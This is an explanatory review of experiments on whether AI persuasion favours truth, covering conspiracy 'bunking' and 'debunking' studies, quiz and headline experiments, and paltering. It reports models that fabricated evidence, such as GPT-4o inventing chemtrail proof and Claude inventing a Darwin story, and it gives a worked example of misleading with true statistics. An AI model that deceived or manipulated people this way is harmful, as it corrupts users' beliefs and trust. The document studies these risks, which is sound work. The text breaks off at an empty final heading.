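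*Just the Facts* provides some better evidence that truth matters. A language model with web search judged how accurate each participant's theory was, and rated about 70% of the theories false or mostly false. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 13.4 points among people with such theories and by 11.0 points overall, which implies a fall of only about 5 points for the rest. In the second experiment, the corresponding falls relative to the control group were 14.0 and 13.2 points, which implies about 11 for the rest. The AI was therefore less persuasive against theories rated more accurate, though the gap was roughly 8 points in the first experiment and 3 in the second.

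This fits the drug example, in which a representative who reports only real trials has fewer favorable ones to choose from when the drug doesn't work. The AI's messages also fit. When the AI argued against plausible theories, slightly fewer of its claims were specific and checkable (36%, compared with 40% for false theories), and more were vague. But participants chose their own theories, so those who believed plausible ones may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew. And if the AI did worse because it had fewer accurate points to make, a model that invents evidence might not have the same problem.

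In 2024, Costello and colleagues wrote that lies might give a model with fewer restrictions more compelling arguments, and they listed whether AI persuades equally well for true and false claims as a key open question. Answering that question requires testing a model that argues both for and against conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later did.

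## Can the same AI talk people into conspiracy theories just as well?

An AI that argues only against conspiracy theories is nearly always arguing for the truth. To find out how much that helps it persuade, Costello and colleagues had language models argue in both directions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments in which 3,996 American adults each discussed one conspiracy theory with a model. Half talked with a model that argued against the theory (debunking), and half with one that argued for it (bunking).

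The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. True claims usually have better evidence, but a model that doesn't have to be accurate can choose whatever sounds most convincing.

In three of the four studies, the prompts for both directions told the model to build the strongest case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. A model with this permission is like the sales representative in the drug example who can make up trials. Truth had no advantage in that example unless the listener could spot the inventions, so these three studies largely test whether people can spot them. The remaining study, the third, replaced the permission with a rule to be accurate, which made bunking much weaker.

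### Why only people who were unsure took part

Having the AI debunk theories with believers, as in the earlier experiments, and promote them to skeptics would make the results hard to compare. Believers and skeptics differ psychologically in many ways, so if the believers changed their minds more, the reason might be the kind of people they were rather than the truth of what they heard. Testing both directions on believers wouldn't work well either, because their ratings have little room to rise.

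The researchers therefore asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to give reasons for both their belief and their doubt. A language model checked whether the answers expressed real uncertainty, and anyone who failed got one more try. Only those who then rated their theory between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory.

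Each participant's own description served as the first message, so the AI responded to what that person thought. Participants could send up to ten messages but typically sent four or five, totaling about 120 words.

Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A language model with web search rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, with the rest in between. Debunking therefore nearly always meant arguing for the true side, so the effect of debunking minus the effect of bunking is a good approximation of the truth advantage.

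### Average belief moved about equally far

The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all of its guardrails removed. The model argued for its assigned side in 97% of bunking conversations and 98% of debunking conversations, so refusals can hardly have affected the comparison. Average belief started at about 55. After a conversation that typically took five minutes, it had fallen by 12.1 points in the debunking group and risen by 13.6 points in the bunking group.

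The truth advantage was therefore −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 1.0. The interval is compatible with no difference between the two directions or a modest advantage for the false side, but not with a truth advantage of more than about 1 point.

In the second study, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o, with all of OpenAI's usual safeguards. The safeguards made little difference, as the model still argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief rose by 11.9 points. Debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points, so the truth advantage was 1.0 point (interval −1.7 to 3.6).

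One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power. Such a large change was unusual, but it shows that made-up evidence can make an undecided person nearly certain of a false claim.

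Averaging the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a truth advantage of about −0.3 points, with an interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.5. Alexander's "weak signal" could still exist, but with GPT-4o it would have to be very weak. Including a control group probably wouldn't have raised the estimate, since correcting for a slight downward drift, like the one in the control group of Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, would lower it.

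The conversations also affected theories that nobody had brought up. In exploratory analyses, bunking increased belief in other conspiracy theories and debunking reduced it.

### Newer models differed from one another

The fourth study, with 1,272 people, used four models more advanced than GPT-4o, with their developers' safeguards in place. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. The other three were at least as persuasive as GPT-4o, both when arguing for conspiracy theories and when arguing against them.

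| Model | Fall in belief after debunking | Rise in belief after bunking | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without guardrails | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

Anthropic's Claude was more persuasive for the false side, and Google's Gemini for the true side. These figures are less precise than GPT-4o's because each model argued each side with only about 160 people. If individual changes varied as much as in the first study, each truth advantage in the last three rows has a margin of error of about 5 points, or somewhat more if larger effects also vary more. With that margin, chance could easily explain Grok's result but not Gemini's, and Claude's is borderline.

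Averaged over the three models, debunking lowered belief by 20.3 points and bunking raised it by 20.1. The truth advantage is 0.2 points, about as close to zero as with GPT-4o. But the average includes one model that was more effective at debunking and another that was more effective at bunking, so it doesn't describe either of them well.

Participants were randomly assigned to models, so the differences between models are hard to attribute to the participants. More likely, the models differ in how well they argue each side. Gemini may have made a weaker case for conspiracy theories even when it followed its instructions, and Claude may have been more inventive. Google also upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study. A truth advantage measured this way is specific to the model and prompt tested.

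Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, raise a related objection to AI persuasion experiments in general. In an ordinary experiment, researchers know exactly what each participant read, but in these experiments they write a short prompt and the model generates the rest. In the 2024 debunking experiments, a one-paragraph prompt led to 1.4 million words of chatbot replies. Wardle and her co-authors ask what the treatment in such a study is, and recommend testing several prompts and models. Costello and colleagues tested several models, but matching prompts don't guarantee that a model argues both sides equally well.

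The larger effects in the fourth study also call for some caution. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as standard GPT-4o, and the conversations typically lasted nearly ten minutes. The participants were also more than ten years younger on average than those in the first two studies. Better arguments may explain much of the increase, but we can't tell how much by comparing the studies.

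Some doubt about the team's earlier work also bears on these results. In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 debunking paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had found that their published analysis didn't screen participants the way the paper described. They reported that a reanalysis gave substantially the same results, and later posted the correction that reduced the number of believers.

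Screening also matters a great deal in the new experiments, because they include only people who are unsure. The researchers report that other cutoffs barely change the main results, and that participants were no more likely to drop out of one group than the other. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments, so the debunking effect has support from outside the team. The bunking effects reported here appeared with several models, but all in one team's experiments.

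### Large changes were more common after debunking

In the first study, debunking and bunking changed participants' beliefs by nearly the same amount on average, but large changes were more common with debunking. In the debunking group, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small changes.

Those 16% account for more than half of the debunking group's average change. Each moved at least 40 points, so together they contributed at least 6.4 of the 12.1 points, and the other 84% moved by at most about 7 points on average. Everyone in the bunking group started above 25, so nobody could rise by more than 74 points. Even if the 7% had all risen that far, the other 93% would still have moved by about 9 points on average.

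Bunking thus persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to mostly give theirs up. Truth did have an advantage in producing these large changes, which may matter more than the average change if people act on a belief only when they are fairly sure of it.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the data, so the difference could be due to chance, though that seems unlikely given its size and a sample of more than a thousand people. The scale is a bigger problem, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, while the reverse is true for someone who starts at 35. Since the average starting point was about 55, more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise, which could explain part of the gap between 16% and 7%.

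If the rest of the gap is real, it may come from the kind of evidence available to each side. One good fact can sometimes rule out a theory, for instance by showing that a supposed plotter was already dead. Evidence for a secret plot is more often only suggestive. Even a model that makes up its evidence may stick to hints and coincidences because they sound plausible. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

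### People gave the bunking model better ratings

In the first study, listeners rated the debunking model's arguments lower than those of the model promoting conspiracy theories, which is the opposite of what we would expect if listeners tend to notice when an argument is bad.

| Rating in the first study | Debunking | Bunking |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the arguments (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.11 |
| Amount of new information (1 to 10) | 5.14 | 6.15 |
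| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Increase in trust in AI (on a scale from 1 to 7) | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Participants considered the two models about equally impartial. The second study found similar differences in the ratings of arguments, new information and collaboration. Its difference in trust was also about the same size as in the first study, but narrowly missed statistical significance. (The paper is inconsistent about the ratings for all the studies combined. Its abstract favors the bunking model and one sentence in its results favors the debunking model, perhaps because someone swapped the labels.)

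In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, people did better at judging short arguments about logic, but they could check those arguments themselves. A participant who reads that a laboratory found unusual metals in rainwater has to take the AI's word for it or look it up.

However, the ratings don't prove that people found the false arguments more convincing as arguments. Participants gave them after the conversation had changed their beliefs, and people tend to think well of arguments for a conclusion they have just accepted. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible. The bunking model encouraged their suspicion that the theory was true, while the debunking model told them they were mistaken, which may be why the debunking model seemed more adversarial.

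In the 2024 debunking transcripts, Wardle and colleagues found people who resisted the chatbot because they thought it was naive. One wrote that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another that they didn't trust official sources as readily as it did. Some got angry at having to argue with a computer. People are much more likely to make the complaint about official sources when an AI defends official accounts than when it attacks them. Wardle and her co-authors worry that such conversations may strengthen some people's beliefs, which wouldn't be visible in the average, a 12-point drop in belief.

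### Who was easier to move

Bunking and debunking both worked across many kinds of conspiracy theory, though better for some than for others. The personal characteristic that mattered most consistently was a general inclination to believe in conspiracies, measured beforehand with statements about secret plots in general. In exploratory analyses of the first three studies, reported in an earlier draft of the paper, people who scored high on this measure responded less to debunking, relative to bunking, than people who scored low.

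This doesn't necessarily mean that they reasoned badly once the conversation began. Someone who thinks governments routinely hide things will be less surprised when an official investigation finds nothing, and so will treat that as weaker evidence against a conspiracy. They will also find a new allegation more plausible. An AI arguing for the false side may therefore have the greatest advantage with people who are already suspicious, even if they start out unsure about the particular theory.

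Politics affected whether debunking or promoting conspiracy theories worked better only in the first study, and trust in AI had no consistent influence on this difference. This is consistent with the earlier finding that debunking works somewhat better on people who trust AI more. If trust makes people more receptive to whatever the AI argues, it will strengthen both effects without changing the difference between them.

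All of these people were unsure to begin with, so we can learn little from the results about people who have made up their minds. In the earlier experiments, AI lowered belief by 12 to 17 points among believers. These four studies don't show whether it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory by as much in someone who is 95% sure that the moon landings were real. Such people may have better reasons for their view, and may be quicker to wonder why an AI is arguing for something so implausible. If so, truth would have an advantage among committed people that this design can't detect. But undecided people may matter most to someone spreading a false theory, since they have less to unlearn.

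### Surprise may have helped the conspiracy side

Costello and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the bunking model more informative because its arguments went against what they expected. Novelty could also have helped it change beliefs. Most Americans have heard the official account of the September 11 attacks many times, but fewer have heard a detailed case against it, and any evidence the model invented would be new to them.

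In the drug example, a listener who already knows about three failed trials has no reason to change her mind when a speaker mentions them again. Someone who is 55% confident in a conspiracy theory may likewise already know some of the best evidence against it. Debunking could then move belief no further than bunking, even if the total evidence for the true side were much stronger and people had weighed it properly.

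The result is still no less worrying in practice, because anyone who invents new evidence can keep producing more, while the true account of an old event changes little. In the fact-checking experiments discussed earlier, novelty may have helped the true side. Neither kind of experiment separates the effect of truth from the effect of novelty.

The design also meant that the true side nearly always denied that something had happened and usually agreed with the official account. People may like or dislike such arguments whether or not they are true. A fuller test would include enough real conspiracies to see whether an AI could talk people out of believing in them. These experiments couldn't do that because only 2% of the theories were rated true.

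### One conversation and no opponent

Wardle and colleagues also object that AI persuasion research mostly defines persuasion as a change in ratings right after a conversation. They would include what people do afterward and whether they start looking for information elsewhere. A participant who moves from 50 to 64 now rates a theory as a bit more likely than not. That shift may become a lasting belief, or it may disappear as soon as she looks the theory up.

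Outside an experiment, she would probably hear from the other side as well. Stafford makes this point about two other AI persuasion experiments in *Language models are persuasive*, and argues that whatever led people to their beliefs in the first place will reassert itself. He also expects people to stop trusting models that lie to them. He notes that books full of lies have existed for thousands of years without making it possible to persuade anyone of anything. He thinks the advantage will go in the long run to whoever makes the case that best fits the facts.

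Stafford wrote in December 2025, before these bunking results, which weaken the part of his argument about trust. In the first study, people trusted AI more after a model that was allowed to lie had argued for a conspiracy theory, and the increase was larger than after debunking. Lies can reduce people's trust in a model only if people find out about them. Trust may fall over months of use, especially if many people catch the same model lying, but it didn't fall in the study's five-minute conversations.

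His argument about opposition is stronger, because nothing in the experiments contradicts it, but opposition alone wouldn't guarantee that people end up closer to the truth. If a bunking AI raised a person's belief by 13 points and a debunking AI then lowered it by 13, she would be as unsure as before, like the listener in the drug example who hears three trials from each side. For ethical reasons, the researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI had probably misled them, and had another AI correct its false claims. Their belief then fell below its starting level, but the researchers had told them the first AI was unreliable, and people rarely get that kind of help when two sides disagree in public.

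## Do people resist false arguments on questions with known answers?

Participants in the conspiracy experiments were unsure to begin with, and most could check little of what the AI told them. Jones and colleagues used questions with known answers, and people could sometimes catch a bad argument just by thinking it through. American psychology students discussed physics, logic, probability and general knowledge with an AI that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. The AI persuaded students of falsehoods about as often as of truths when they were unsure of their answers, but it usually did better with truths when they were confident.

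### How Jones and colleagues scored persuasion

One of the questions is whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person sitting in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock pushes aside its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. That is less water, since rock is denser than water. Only 19% of students got this right in a trial run.

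Each student first answered 30 two-option questions and rated her confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. She then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model had hidden instructions to persuade her of an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. She knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged 1.2 minutes in the first experiment.

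The researchers counted a success when the student chose the AI's answer afterward. They also measured how far her confidence moved. Suppose she is 20% confident that the water rises, and after the conversation she is 80% confident that it falls. On a scale from −100 (certain that it rises) to 100 (certain that it falls), she has moved from −20 to 80. The researchers halve this 100-point difference to 50 so that it can be compared with results from studies that use a scale of 0 to 100.

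Some students would have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues assumed that a student with no confidence in her answer would switch by chance half the time, and that one who was certain would never switch. A student who was 20% confident would switch by chance 40% of the time.

### Unsure students and confident students

The last of the five conversations was about one of the questions the student felt least sure of, and the AI always argued against the student's answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, it succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer and 76% when arguing for the right one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only about 60 conversations on each side, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the AI could still have been modestly more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. In the second experiment, however,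 students' confidence moved almost exactly as far toward wrong answers as toward right ones.

The first conversation was about an answer the student felt sure of. In the first two experiments combined, when the AI disagreed with her, it persuaded her 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

| Conversation | Average initial confidence | AI argued for the right answer | AI argued for the wrong answer |
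|---|---|---|---|
| Last, first experiment | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| First, first experiment | About 90% | 81% | 61% |
| First, second experiment | About 90% | 88% | 54% |

Prior knowledge could produce this pattern. An answer given with 21% confidence is close to a guess. A student who guessed right can defend her answer little better than one who guessed wrong, so truth would have an advantage only if the AI's arguments for it were better. A student who is confident and right is more likely to have a reason for her answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar was half full on day 9. If the AI argues for day 5, a student who understands the problem can reply that the jar would then have been full on day 6. A student who confidently answers day 5 has probably just halved ten, and the AI can use the same argument to show her the mistake.

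Jones and colleagues found further support when they combined the AI conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Most of the change came from people who started with the right answer. Their chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

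But when the AI argues against whatever a person believes, everyone who hears the false case starts out right and everyone who hears the true case starts out wrong. People who are right might simply be more stubborn. The third experiment, with 420 students, tested this by giving some of them only a one-line message stating the AI's answer. Among students who never learned the correct answers, this message succeeded 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. In the corresponding conversations, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. So students who were right were harder to move than students who were wrong only when the AI argued for its answer. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though, because the gap was small in the first of these conversations, at 65% against 59%.

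### What else differed between the questions

The first and last conversations differed in more than confidence. By the last one, students had spent four rounds with the same adviser. The researchers had also planned to compare true and false answers in the last conversation, but they made that comparison for the first one after seeing the data.

The questions were different too. Nearly a third of the last conversations in the first two experiments were about two questions that made up less than 2% of the earlier conversations. One was whether you can see both coasts of Ireland, at its widest point, from a plane at 30,000 feet in clear weather (you can). The other was how long someone on the moon, with the Earth directly overhead, would have to wait for it to set (it never sets, because the same side of the moon always faces the Earth). A student who doesn't know the relevant distances or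 orbits will find it hard to catch a false argument about either.

Part of the apparent effect of confidence may come from the questions people are confident about. Students often felt sure about the sourdough question, and its wrong answer is so hard to defend that GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. The researchers' statistical models allowed for some questions being easier to argue about than others, but not for truth having a larger advantage on some of them. Concessions can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the AI conceded in only four of the 290 first conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled.

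That advantage did vary widely. The AI was more persuasive when it argued falsely that the repeating decimal 0.999... doesn't equal 1 than when it argued correctly that it does. This is a small version of Alexander's epistemic trap, since the wrong answer seems obvious and the proof of the right one feels like a trick.

### How much protection knowledge gives

In the last conversation of the third experiment, the AI argued against the right answer each student felt surest of. Students were 95% confident in these answers on average, but the AI still changed them 42% of the time. Almost nobody gave up a right answer in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4.5's ability to invent whatever claims it needed and answer objections may explain the difference. Some students may also have been right without being able to explain why.

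Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects, though they answered more questions correctly. Knowing a subject in general may matter less than having a reason for the particular answer.

Students were also at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. The questions were designed to be tricky, so people are probably better calibrated in everyday life. But people often ask an AI about something because they don't know the answer, and these experiments found little or no truth advantage when people didn't know the answer.

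### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

A listener who can't judge the arguments could still judge the adviser by its record. Jones and colleagues therefore also varied whether the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the first experiment, but not the second, students saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table gives the AI's success in the fifth conversation.

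| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The third experiment confirmed this, with researchers randomly assigning students to receive feedback or not. This time the AI tried to talk students out of right answers they were confident in. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which isn't a significant difference.

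Even with feedback, students in the first experiment adjusted only partly. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other answer. Yet after four errors in a row, students followed the AI 61% of the time, well above the chance rate of about 40%, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought it was almost equally likely that the AI was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

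Feedback seems to have made students distrust the adviser in general, not just its false arguments. In the first experiment, true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones in changing students' confidence with the adviser that had always been wrong than with either of the others. This result is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers ran many such tests, but it makes sense, since a student who expects a falsehood will also discount a true claim from the same adviser.

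In the early conversations, the students without feedback often rejected false answers they were sure were wrong, but this didn't make them warier later. Jones and colleagues suggest that a student may be confident enough to keep her own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, people who reject a false answer in one conversation may still accept one in the next.

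### A quiz with money at stake

Jones and colleagues didn't pay students for right answers, and people might resist falsehoods better when mistakes cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered £10 bonuses to the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders. The research first appeared as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

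In the main experiment, 888 Americans took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, some chatted about each question with another person, and some chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the chat partner, or persuader, was randomly instructed to steer the quiz taker toward the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Claude falsely told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, and invented the explanation that people thought of the *Beagle* because he had written about beagles.

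A follow-up with 559 people used DeepSeek v3 and replaced questions about future events, such as the weather, with questions about finance and conspiracies. The truth advantage in this table is the gain from truthful persuasion minus the loss from deceptive persuasion, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Change with truthful persuasion | Change with deceptive persuasion | Truth advantage |
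|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 | −15.1 | −2.9 |
| Human | 70.2% | +7.8 | −7.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 | −17.5 | −9.2 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it argued for true or false answers. In percentage points, neither AI moved people further when it argued for the truth, but people who got 70% right alone could gain at most 30 points, while they could lose 70. As a share of the possible change, truthful Claude eliminated 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while deceptive Claude eliminated 22% of their right answers. The figures for DeepSeek are 34% and 23%. Percentage points better measure how much the AI helped or harmed people's scores, but the share of the possible change better measures how hard people were to persuade.

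Liu and colleagues also left out twelve questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly alone. Claude's gain then rose to 15.3 points and its loss shrank to 10.9, so the truth advantage went from negative to 4.4 points.

Those easy questions provide another test of whether prior knowledge helps people resist false arguments. The published averages imply that people chose the wrong answer on them roughly 30% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with about 50% on the other questions. Fewer than 10% chose the wrong answer on the easy questions when they worked without help. Knowing the answer helped people resist, but Claude still misled many of them.

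In the same experiment, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was correct and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this 43-point gap would have existed even if Claude had said nothing, because people usually choose the right answer on their own. The gap therefore overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth.

Quiz takers received no feedback during the quiz, yet Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. Its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer it argued against, and 60.5% of the time afterward. People who stay confident may be harder to persuade in general, which would account for part of that drop. These results seem to conflict with the finding that students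 didn't learn to distrust a bad adviser without feedback. One likely reason for the difference is that many quiz questions were easy enough for people to see that Claude was wrong without being told. For example, one asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong".

### AI explanations of news headlines

News headlines are harder to check by reasoning alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 true or false headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation. The AI sometimes labeled true headlines false and false ones true.

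Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps because it's easier to make an invented event vivid than the absence of one. The methods section of an earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives an example. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organization hadn't said anything about one, while the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a name and a stop in Raleigh.

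Another possible reason is that readers who judge most headlines correctly have more room on the scale to move toward a wrong rating than toward a right one. This doesn't affect the comparison between deceptive explanations and deceptive labels, since both push ratings in the same direction. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than deceptive labels, which is better evidence that giving reasons for a falsehood makes people more likely to believe it.

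People found an explanation less credible when it didn't logically support its conclusion. For instance, one headline was about the TV network Newsmax planning to expand, and an explanation for why it was true was that Newsmax had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Even if that were correct, it wouldn't show that the network planned to expand. A reader can notice such a gap, but not an invented fact, from the text alone.

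The AI was GPT-3, a much older model than the others in this section, and the researchers selected its explanations from a larger set, so the result may not hold for a current chatbot. The 2024 version also included trivia, and one example wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the explanation labeled deceptive said. The published version doesn't include the trivia, but an experiment on truth depends on the researchers having the right answers.

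### Why the results differ

The unsure students resemble the undecided participants in Costello and colleagues' tests of bunking and debunking. Truth had no clear advantage on average in either group. Finding the same result on such different topics suggests that a provable answer gives truth an advantage only if the listener knows enough to recognize the proof. Laughlin and Ellis made such knowledge one of their conditions for a demonstrable answer.

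The first conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments provide the fairest comparison of true and false arguments for people who are sure of their answers. People who heard the true case were about as confident in the opposite answer as people who heard the false one, so neither argument had more room to change beliefs. The quiz mixed questions that nearly everyone could answer with questions that many people got wrong, and its overall truth advantage depends on that mixture. The headline experiment gave readers one short explanation and no chance to question it, and its comparison of honest and deceptive explanations may also reflect unequal room to change beliefs.

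In both the student and quiz experiments, the prompts allowed the AI to lie, and it often did. Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, the AI made false claims in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. These results therefore mostly measure how well people resist invented claims, and they may not apply to an AI that has to keep to the facts.

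## Can an AI mislead with accurate statements, and does an accuracy rule stop it?

In the experiments described so far, an AI arguing for false claims was usually allowed to lie. In the third of their four studies on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate statements. This made it much worse at promoting the theories, but it was about as good at debunking them as before. It still raised belief in false theories, partly because true statements can mislead.

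### How true statements mislead

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish paltering (misleading with true statements) from lying by commission (saying something false) and lying by omission (just leaving out something relevant). For instance, the seller of a car with engine trouble palters if he answers a question about it by saying, truthfully, that the car started the first time this morning. Rogers and his co-authors found that paltering is common in negotiations. Other researchers have accused one co-author, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers. In *Living #49* on the Many Co-Authors website, three of the other four co-authors state that she collected data for only one pilot study in this paper, and the fourth doesn't know.

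Paltering can be as simple as putting two facts side by side. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the example of someone who arrives late, apologizes, and mentions an accident on the freeway. The accident happened, but it isn't why the person is late.

Suppose a disease breaks out in a town of 10,000 people, and an AI persuader is instructed to convince a resident that officials are hiding the failure of a vaccine. It writes: "The outbreak sent 60 people to the hospital. Of these, 36 had received the vaccine and only 24 had not. The health department has never issued a press release about these figures." Every sentence is true, but because the message leaves out one fact, the resident concludes that the vaccine doesn't work.

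The AI left out that 9,000 of the 10,000 residents had received the vaccine. The outbreak therefore put 4 in every 1,000 vaccinated people in the hospital (36 of 9,000), compared with 24 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people (24 of 1,000). If the vaccine were useless, about 54 of the 60 patients would have been vaccinated. Only 36 were, which is strong evidence that the vaccine works, although the figure sounded like evidence against it. The sentence about the press release sounds suspicious only to someone who already thinks the figures are damaging.

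Costello and colleagues use "local truth" for the truth of each claim in an argument and "global truth" for the truth of its conclusion. The vaccine argument is locally true but globally false. A fact-checker who examined it sentence by sentence would find no errors. The resident could catch the problem only by asking how many people in town had been vaccinated.

### GPT-4o with an accuracy rule

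The third study had 818 participants and used standard GPT-4o. The researchers removed the prompt's permission to invent evidence, told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", and asked it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
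| Without guardrails | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with accuracy rule | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truth advantage was 6.4 points with the rule (interval roughly 3.4 to 9.5), compared with 1.0 for the same model without it. The rule seems to have increased the advantage because it mainly restricted the false side. Without it, standard GPT-4o invented almost a quarter of its checkable claims when arguing for the false side, but rarely invented evidence when debunking, even though it was allowed to.

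Participants in the third study were randomly assigned to bunking or debunking, so the difference between 4.6 and 11.0 is solid evidence that the model argued better for the true side under the rule. The comparison with the earlier studies is weaker. Participants were recruited separately, and those in the third study averaged 48 years of age, about 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers also didn't register their analyses in advance, and they made two changes to the prompt at once, so some of the effect may come from no longer inviting the model to make things up. Debunking may also have become slightly less effective. Its effect was 1.9 points smaller than in the second study, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 5 points.

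### Changing sides and weaker arguments

The rule weakened bunking in two ways. First, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory in 14.8% of the bunking conversations. The researchers read these 60 conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to Alexander's idea that logic can prove only true things, because an instruction to be accurate led the model to abandon its assigned side. When debunking, the model argued for its assigned side 99.5% of the time.

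Second, the model was less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory. In those conversations, bunking had 64% of the effect it had with the standard model in the second study.

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the first cause, but judging by their figures, the two seem to have mattered about equally. For belief to rise by 4.6 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the conversations where the model complied. So weaker arguments cut the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8, and changing sides cut it further to 4.6.

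This estimate is rough because the model may have complied most readily when a theory had some real evidence behind it. The researchers made a fairer comparison between bunking conversations in which the model complied and debunking conversations in which it would have complied if asked to bunk. Bunking was still less effective by 3.1 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 6.1. So about half of the truth advantage remains when the model stays on its assigned side, but the evidence for this remaining advantage is much less certain.

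### What the fact-checking could miss

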